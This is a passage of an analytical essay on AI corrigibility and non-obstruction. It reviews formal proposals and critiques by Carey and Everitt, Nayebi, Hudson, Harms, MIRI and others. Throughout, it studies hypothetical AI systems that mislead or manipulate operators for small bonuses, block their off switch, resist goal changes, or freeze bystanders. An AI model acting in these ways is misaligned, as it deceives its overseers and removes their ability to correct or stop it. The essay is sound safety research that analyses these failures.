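Carey and Everitt give an example in which both designs fail. An operator is equally likely to want the AI to continue or to shut down. The AI earns a small bonus if it misleads the operator, say because a vague report takes less time to write than an accurate one. Neither design gives the AI a reason to turn down the bonus, so it misleads the operator and then obeys whatever request results. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than the 0 from a shutdown.

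The printed formulas for this example don't quite match the text, but one reading gives the right figure. In that reading, continuing is worth 3 to an operator who wants it and −4 to one who doesn't, and misled operators ask for a shutdown at random. A quarter of the time the AI continues for an operator who wants it to, and a quarter of the time for one who doesn't, so the average is 3/4 − 1 = −1/4. With an accurate report, operators would ask for a shutdown exactly when they wanted one, and the average would be 3/2.

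Carey and Everitt do prove that each design works under certain conditions. Both proofs depend on the assumption that an indifferent AI will leave the human vigilant, which fails in the example. Indifference removes one motive for obstructing people, so it may make non-obstruction more likely, but it can't guarantee it.

### Working out what people want

A different approach, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, gives the AI the human's utility as its objective without telling it what that utility is. The AI has to infer what the human wants from what they do, so it has a reason to pay attention to them. Carey and Everitt cite a proof by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that such an AI will follow a human who gives optimal instructions.

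Whether an AI should ask its user before acting depends partly on how reliable the user is. Suppose an AI thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6. If it asks first and the user always answers correctly, the expected value is 8, because the user blocks the action when it would do harm. But if the user answers wrongly 30% of the time, the expected value of asking falls to 5, so the AI acts without asking. That is the right choice if its estimates are accurate, but if it has underestimated the user's reliability or the danger, the user has lost the chance to correct it.

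Carey and Everitt's example concerns an AI that is wrong about how people respond to manipulation. An operator is equally likely to want a shutdown, plan A or plan B. Carrying out the plan the operator wants is worth 1, carrying out an unwanted plan is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. Manipulating the operator adds a small bonus but distorts what they ask for. The AI believes that a manipulated operator asks for the option after the one they want, in the cycle shutdown, A, B, shutdown. It therefore manipulates the operator and corrects for this by choosing the option before the one they ask for.

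If the AI is right about the operator, it always finds the option they want. The average is then slightly above 2/3, because the operator gets 1 in two cases out of three and 0 in the third. But suppose manipulation makes this operator ask for the previous option instead.

| Operator wants | Operator asks for | AI's choice | Utility without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Plan B | Plan A | −1 |
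| Plan A | Shutdown | Plan B | −1 |
| Plan B | Plan A | Shutdown | 0 |
| Average | | | −2/3 |

An AI that manipulates nobody and does what it hears gets 2/3 with either kind of operator. The manipulative AI risks a loss of 4/3 for the sake of the bonus. (The bonus has to be tiny for these figures to hold. The printed formula makes it a whole point, which would raise the average in the table to 0.)

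Learning what people want can therefore lead to good results, and Carey and Everitt give conditions under which an AI that does this always shuts down when it should. The AI must know the human's values for certain by the time it decides, know everything the human has observed, and control its own shutdown. The human must never ask for a shutdown without needing one. These conditions are demanding, and even an AI that meets them for people's actual values might obstruct people with other values. Learning what people want makes non-obstruction likely only if the AI has an accurate model of the human.

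### A guarantee that needs the answer first

The fourth design is Carey and Everitt's own. It maximises any reward the designers choose, but considers only policies that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance. If at least one such policy exists, the AI will choose one, so by their theorem it is non-obstructive for every change of goal that preserves vigilance. The proof takes one line because the design imposes the definition.

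But vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the AI to maximise it, and would have much less need to instruct the AI afterwards. Carey and Everitt add that instructions could still help the AI avoid obstructing people whose values change. They accept, though, that corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the AI's goal, so a method that needs the correct goal isn't a satisfactory solution.

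In practice, designers would have to approximate the constraints. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, or that designers could train the AI to explain the plan's consequences. Tools that inspect the AI's internal workings might detect lies. Penalties for high-impact actions could encourage caution without a precise account of what people value. These methods might help, but the guarantee holds only if vigilance is certain.

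### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

Nayebi avoids putting the human's values into the safety rules at all. He begins with a negative result about agents that maximise a single reward. Suppose that shutting down earns 0, that some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and that the agent can tamper with its reward so that it receives more than twice the normal maximum forever. No single reward function can then satisfy all five of his criteria for corrigibility across every environment of this kind. So he gives the AI five separate objectives, in order of priority:

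1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's approval, −1 for acting or shutting down without it.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: the average change across a set of auxiliary goals, as in attainable utility preservation.
5. The task: a payoff between −*B* and *B*.

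The AI maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one. For example, the first weight has to satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅.

Suppose *B* is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. If the AI waits instead of acting, it gains 20 points on deference. It loses at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, a total of 19. It loses nothing on switch access, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. So it waits, regardless of the task. A similar condition stops the task from outweighing low impact, provided that any action with an impact incurs a large enough penalty. With these weights, a penalty of 0.5 subtracts 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the task can add, but a penalty of 0.1 subtracts only half a point, which the task could outweigh.

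A real AI would have to learn these objectives, and it would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the chance of breaking a safety rule in one round is at most

*C* × (planning error + 4 × error in the learned objectives),

where *C* is smaller if the weights are further apart. If every action with an impact loses at least 0.5 on the fourth objective, the weights above give a *C* of 3.2, so with both errors at 0.01 the bound is 16%. Multiplying all the weights by ten would divide *C* by ten, but it would also magnify any mistake in what the AI had learned about each objective. Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to AI systems that create other agents. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI will ever break the rules after somebody has hacked it, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

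Low impact again depends on what "doing nothing" means. In the 2025 version of the paper, doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was, while the 2026 version uses the stepwise inaction baseline. Nayebi's examples of auxiliary goals are whether the AI can still be switched off and whether its objectives remain the same. These goals protect people's control over the AI, but not their ability to pursue other goals, such as painting a wall blue.

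In the one-round game, the design makes an AI non-obstructive for a vigilant person. Whatever their goal, they do at least as well as they would with a shutdown, because the AI waits for their answer and accepts it. But the design doesn't ensure vigilance, since the AI can meet the requirement to tell the truth by sending no message. If people approve requests without understanding them, the design makes some kinds of obstruction less likely but guarantees nothing about the result.

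### An assistant that stops at the decision

None of these designs is meant to make people more capable. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes one that is, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the assistant guessed wrong. So the researchers train theirs to write whatever is predictable and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

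One way to train a coding assistant is to cut a finished program at a random point and have a language model estimate how likely the text after the cut is, at each possible length. The longest stretch whose likelihood is above a threshold becomes the training target, so the assistant learns to write that much and no more. For instance, it might finish the line that reads in the data and leave the programmer to decide how to sort it. The method needs no ratings from people and doesn't infer what the programmer wants.

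The connection with empowerment is that the influence a person's next piece of text has on the future, measured in bits, can't exceed how unpredictable that text is. If a continuation is 80% likely, writing it gives the person at most about 0.32 bits of influence, so they lose little by letting the assistant write it.

In a simulation, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Ellis and colleagues report that their assistants raised its success rate by 192% on average, compared with assistants trained to imitate fixed lengths of text. They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who each used both the new assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions.

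| | Empowering assistant | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants also tended to find its suggestions more relevant, by 61% to 39%, but the study was so small that this difference could easily be chance. In the human study, a continuation had to be only about 6% likely for the assistant to write it, compared with about 80% in the simulation, so the assistant often wrote text that could well be wrong.

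These results are encouraging, but they concern something that is only similar to non-obstruction. Everybody was trying to pass the same kind of test, so the study can't show how the assistant affects people with unusual goals. If a programmer wanted an unconventional solution, the assistant might confidently complete the conventional one. The programmer could reject the suggestion, so the harm would be small. The harm would be greater if an agent carried out predictable actions without asking, an extension that Ellis and colleagues suggest.

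### Helping one person at another's expense

Turner's game has only one human, so an AI could pass his test by helping its owner while making life harder for everyone else. Yang and colleagues studied how often this happens in simulations. A user and a bystander move around a five-by-five grid to reach their own goals, and an assistant helps the user by moving boxes. The researchers trained one set of assistants to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither set was rewarded for harming the bystander.

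They then measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened over the next three steps, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than the random one did, based on 100 layouts for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
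|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes parked itself on the bystander's goal. Another assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect the assistants that inferred a goal treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistants already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less to gain from freezing the bystander. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage. One that could move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

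These percentages compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random, while Turner's baseline is an assistant that is off, so they aren't rates of obstruction in his sense. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moves the box because the user doesn't need that corner. An assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander, so the trained one counts as reducing their influence. But the bystander would also be stuck with the assistant off. Freezing somebody who could otherwise walk to their goal is obstruction by either standard.

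Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to increase the sum of the two people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where an assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward. They gave both people equal weight, but note that we don't know the right weights, and that an assistant among many bystanders would need to know what each of them could do. Heitzig and Potham's proposal to increase a total of human power raises the same question of how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

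One could instead apply Turner's test to everyone: each person must do no worse with the AI on, for every goal in that person's set. This needs no weights, but it gives everybody a veto. Yang and colleagues mention a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Suppose she and her team would each score 50 without it. If it books so many rooms for her that she scores 80 and they score 20, the total is still 100, so an AI that maximised the sum would rank the two outcomes equally. The stricter test forbids this. It would allow the assistant to find unused hours and raise both scores to 60, but if every hour is already taken and any gain for her is a loss for them, the assistant can pass only by leaving the bookings unchanged.

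## Does non-obstruction show that corrigibility suits goal-directed agents?

A scheduling assistant that leaves every booking unchanged can pass Turner's test whatever its goal. An AI whose goal gives it every reason to resist correction can also pass, as long as it does no damage. Non-obstruction therefore can't settle the long-running dispute about whether corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it goes against the way capable agents pursue goals. It does help separate two easily confused questions, whether an agent leaves people able to get what they want and whether it lets them change its goal, since a goal-directed agent can do either without the other.

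### What "anti-natural" means

MIRI's researchers make the broadest version of the claim. They repeat the familiar argument that an agent with almost any goal does better by keeping that goal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that the thinking that makes an AI useful also makes it hard to constrain, because solving hard problems means finding unexpected plans and working around obstacles. Suppose a delivery company's AI is very good at finding another route when a bridge closes. Its programmers' approval process is also an obstacle when it holds up a delivery. The programmers can try to make an exception for themselves, but that exception conflicts with everything else the AI has learned. MIRI expects that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil at least one of the two, though it allows that researchers many decades from now might manage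 both.

Much of MIRI's confidence comes from failures on a toy problem. The task is to design an AI that pursues one goal, U₁, until somebody presses a button, and another goal, U₂, afterwards. An obvious attempt is to give the AI a combined goal that equals U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. This AI has no reason to delete the code that switches goals. But like the agent rewarded for shutting down, it has a reason to cause or prevent a press whenever one goal is easier to score well on than the other.

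Another idea is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. The AI then has a reason to terrify people into pressing it whenever something goes wrong. If every setback would lead to a press, and the AI believes presses can't happen, it will conclude that setbacks can't happen either. MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good answer. Its researchers think a natural design for correctable AI would probably have shown up in simple models, and that real systems will only add complications.

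Some commenters on the post reply that the toy models assume the difficulty from the start, because their agents maximise expected utility. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it does this. One commenter objects that people, companies, animals and language models don't behave much like this, partly because thinking uses energy and a perfect maximiser would need an impossible amount of it. A defender of the theorem compares it to Newton's theory of gravity, which remains useful despite its exceptions. Another commenter points out that physicists know where Newton's theory fails, but nobody has a comparable rule for when an intelligent agent will act like a maximiser. The toy results do seem to show a real problem for maximisers, but they are much weaker evidence about systems that may not be maximisers.

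In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Rubi Hudson argues for a narrower claim, that only one part of corrigibility, not resisting modification, is anti-natural, meaning that a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly capture it. Suppose an agent ranks final outcomes by how many titanium cubes they contain, and its programmers want to be able to switch it to making spheres. If it ranks a world of cubes above a world of spheres, it will resist the switch. If it ranks spheres higher, it will try to bring the switch about. If it ranks them equally, it accepts the switch but has no preference for cubes. In 2021, Turner showed that in a simple model, an agent that cares only about the final state is willing to accept every possible correction only if it values all the final states equally.

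Hudson thinks an ordinary ranking of end states can capture most of the other things people want from corrigibility. He says building an incorrigible helper is bad for the same reason as steering an asteroid into the Earth, because both do irreversible damage. A ranking that favours end states close to the starting point, and easy to return from, would count against both. He treats manipulation the same way. A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in a hundred years whether somebody had manipulated him in 2032. Hudson answered that low-impact, reversible behaviour would prevent manipulation in the short term, but granted that nobody yet knows how to produce it. The commenter seems to have found a real gap, since two worlds can end up alike even if somebody was tricked in only one of them.

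### Passing the test with any motive

Turner's test allows ties, so an AI that shuts down as soon as it starts passes for any ordinary goal set, whether it shuts down deliberately or because of a bug.

Max Harms describes a similar case in his work on corrigibility. Sleepy-Bot is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to deactivate itself, and it doesn't care whether it stays deactivated. It would probably be harmless, but it would be useless, and Harms warns that an AI with a slightly different goal could be dangerous. For example, an AI that wanted to make sure nobody ever woke it again might have a reason to get rid of everyone who could.

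A cube maximiser can also pass the non-obstruction test if it is weak enough. If it is locked in a room with a single block of titanium, it will make a few cubes, which does people almost no harm. It would disable its off switch if it could reach it. If the same machine runs a factory and can reach the switch, it may obstruct nearly everyone. Its goal gives it the same reason to resist in both places, but it passes the test only in the locked room.

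### An agent that maximises the smallest change

A capable, goal-directed agent might still be non-obstructive because of what it aims at. A capable maximiser of a fixed outcome usually won't be, since it produces a spike in the landscape, but an agent can have a different kind of objective. The agent described below and the conclusions about it are inferences from Turner's definition. Turner, Hudson, Harms and MIRI don't propose this agent.

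For each goal *P* in *S*, let *g*(*P*, π) be the change in the human's attainable utility from switching on an AI with policy π:

*g*(*P*, π) = V(*P*, pol(*P*), on, π) − V(*P*, pol(*P*), off, π).

The agent chooses the policy whose smallest change across *S* is as large as possible:

choose π to maximise the minimum of *g*(*P*, π) over all *P* in *S*.

If some available policy lowers none of the goals in *S*, this agent is non-obstructive for *S*. The proof takes two lines, assuming that a best policy exists:

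1. Let π₀ be a policy that lowers none of the goals, so its smallest change is at least 0.
2. The agent's policy has a smallest change at least as large as π₀'s, so it is also at least 0, and no goal in *S* loses.

The table applies this rule to the scores from the earlier example with four goals.

| Policy | Human values | Blue paint | Paperclips | Torture | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
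| Switch off at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise paperclips | −48 | −48 | +50 | −48 | −48 |
| Empower people | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Help with blue paint, block torture | +5 | +45 | +5 | −45 | −45 |

The agent would empower people, or switch itself off if it couldn't. The proof doesn't depend on how we scale the payoffs, because multiplying a goal's payoffs by ten can't turn a loss into a gain. Scaling may still affect which non-obstructive policy the agent picks. If every available policy lowers the payoff for some goal, the agent minimises the worst loss but still obstructs somebody.

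So an agent can choose its plans by how well they score and still be non-obstructive. But it needn't be corrigible. Suppose its programmers decide to turn it into a cube maximiser. The agent predicts that this would leave people worse off for most goals, so the change scores badly on its present objective and the agent has a reason to prevent it. People might be glad of that if the programmers were making a mistake. But the agent has taken the decision away from them, and it would do the same if its prediction were wrong.

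Collman's objection also applies again in full, because this agent follows non-obstruction as an instruction and is not just described by it. The agent would withhold the better plan from the person who can't tell *P* from *Q*.

### Goals that people don't have

The agent's objective depends on what people would do if they had different goals, so it doesn't rank actual outcomes. In the shoe shop, a buyer who wants blue might have the same conversation with an honest AI as with a manipulative one, and leave with the same pair. The agent would still rank the two policies differently if *S* includes wanting red shoes.

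Adding a record of the sale to the end state doesn't help, because the record covers only the conversation that took place. We could add the AI's program and work out what it would have done for other customers, but then we would be scoring the program rather than the result. So the agent isn't a counterexample to Hudson's narrower claim, because it avoids obstructing people only by having an objective that isn't a ranking of end states. It would also be hard to train, since a reward for good sales would be the same for both AIs. To tell them apart, the designers would need the human policy function that Turner says nobody can write down.

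An agent with a wrong model of people could resist correction while believing that it complies. Suppose an AI runs a town's water supply. It believes that residents who reach for the off switch are panicking, and that the outcomes are the same for every goal in *S*:

| | AI's estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Never switched on | 50 | 50 |
| Lets residents switch it off | 40 | 70 |
| Blocks the switch and carries on | 60 | 30 |

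The AI blocks the switch, expecting to raise every score by 10, but it lowers every score by 20 because it missed a leak that the residents had noticed. The residents can't easily correct its model of them either, because it expects that a corrected version of itself would let them harm themselves by using the switch.

If every estimated change is within *e* points of the truth, the agent lowers any goal by at most 2*e* points. The harmless policy π₀ has an estimated smallest change of at least −*e*, so the policy the agent chooses does too, and its true smallest change is at least −2*e*. But somebody would have to establish the error limit *e* for people with goals nobody has ever observed.

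In a discussion of a related problem, a commenter told Hudson that an AI wanting whatever people want would naturally accept modification, because it would treat a request to shut down as evidence that it had misunderstood them. Hudson replied that an AI with only an approximate idea of what people want would resist further refinement, so it would have to be considering the right goal from the start. The commenter pointed out that scientists improve their theories without beginning with the true one. This is a good answer if the AI regards its present view as provisional, but that attitude is what its designers are trying to produce. MIRI describes a worse possibility, in which the AI works out where its learning would end up and then ignores people who are trying to tell it that they set the learning up wrongly.

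### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms would give an AI only one top-level goal, which is to be corrigible to its principal, the person or group in charge of it. If developers train an AI to be equally corrigible and ethical, he expects it to resist changes to its rough idea of ethics, as it would with any other goal. If they train it only to be corrigible and it ends up mostly corrigible, it should help people fix the remaining flaws. He also thinks corrigibility is a much simpler target than human values, so training is more likely to get close to it.

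He considers anti-naturalness perhaps the best argument against his plan. An AI that is learning to be competent will learn to protect itself from interference. Even a corrigible AI should shelter from an electromagnetic pulse that could destroy its circuits, and it could wrongly extend that habit to programmers who want to change it. But he sees this as a training pressure of unknown strength, not a proof that corrigible agents can't exist. He points out that agents rarely drive in circles as a means to another goal, yet it isn't hard to train one to do so. He also thinks a goal doesn't have to be a ranking of end states, since an agent could score whole histories by how corrigibly it had behaved in them. If he is right, a goal-directed agent can be corrigible by having corrigibility as its goal, and the argument for this doesn't use non-obstruction.

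Harms doubts that non-obstruction adds much. Corrigibility directs attention to observable behaviour, such as whether an AI shuts down when asked, while he sees non-obstruction as mainly a conceptual tool for toy problems. He asks why, if the aim is robustly better outcomes, we shouldn't simply talk about those. Turner would presumably answer that people don't know which outcomes are better by their own true goal, which is why he uses a set of goals. Harms also notes that an AI could ignore its principal and maximise a mixture of goals, causing a catastrophe without a spike. That counts against using spikes as a warning sign, but not against the test itself, because a low, flat landscape still falls below the one without the AI.

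Harms has a stronger argument against Turner's hope that an AI that nearly wants to help will modify itself until it fully does. Suppose 90% of what an AI values is getting people what they want and 10% is a stray proxy, such as smiles. If it drops the proxy and helps people perfectly, it gets 90% of the maximum possible value by its current standards. If it nudges people into caring more about smiles and then helps them, it might get 82% from helping and 9% from smiles, for a total of 91%. It therefore has no reason to drop the proxy. Harms concludes that removing the proxy would depend on people wanting to correct the AI and the AI wanting to comply.

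Under Harms's plan, a purely corrigible AI would build a biological weapon if its principal insisted after several warnings, so the outcome depends on who the principal is. Harms has since acknowledged serious flaws in the proposal, and his first attempt at a formal measure of corrigibility failed.

### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson has tried to solve the part of the problem that he considers anti-natural. In the 2025 version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, a goal counts as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if requests sent through the proper channels could never change its goal. An agent with such a goal has no reason to put any effort into avoiding those requests.

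The construction first lets the agent reject updates at no loss to its goal, so sacrificing value to prevent them becomes pointless. It then rewards each action according to how well that action would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent cares only about the reward for its present action, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later. In this example, with invented numbers, finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch subtracts 1, the bonus is 0.1, and the human will stop the agent if they can.

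| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the agent leaves the switch alone and stops when asked. Hudson proves that the construction works for any goal that doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake. Until somebody requests an update, the agent also performs as well as it would have under the original goal, provided that the world responds to its actions and not to its goal. It seems to avoid the failure in which an AI terrifies people after a setback, because it considers what would happen if it ignored requests rather than assuming that they are impossible, so setbacks still count.

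This is a serious answer to anyone who thinks no useful goal can accept modification. It fits Hudson's own narrower claim, though, because the reward depends on the chosen action and a prediction, not on the end state. MIRI's concern is partly about what training produces as AI becomes more capable, and there is still little evidence on that. In one small simulated world, agents had to disable an illegitimate shutdown signal while leaving a legitimate one alone. Agents trained with Hudson's method usually did so, while those trained in other ways almost never did. In another, where a request changed which fruit the agent should pick, his method came closest to the intended behaviour, but giving agents a large reward for being updated also worked well. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that language models writing code also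 accepted shutdown and changes of goal when their prompts described the new kind of goal.

Hudson's agent can still obstruct people. If the original goal was to make paperclips, the new goal leads to the same actions until an update arrives, and Hudson acknowledges that the agent may do permanent damage before then. His definition also doesn't protect the off switch from accidents. If the quickest way to make paperclips happens to crush the switch, the agent will crush it, because it would have done the same if nobody could ever change its goal. With an accurate model of people, the agent that maximises the smallest change would avoid the damage but might refuse the update.
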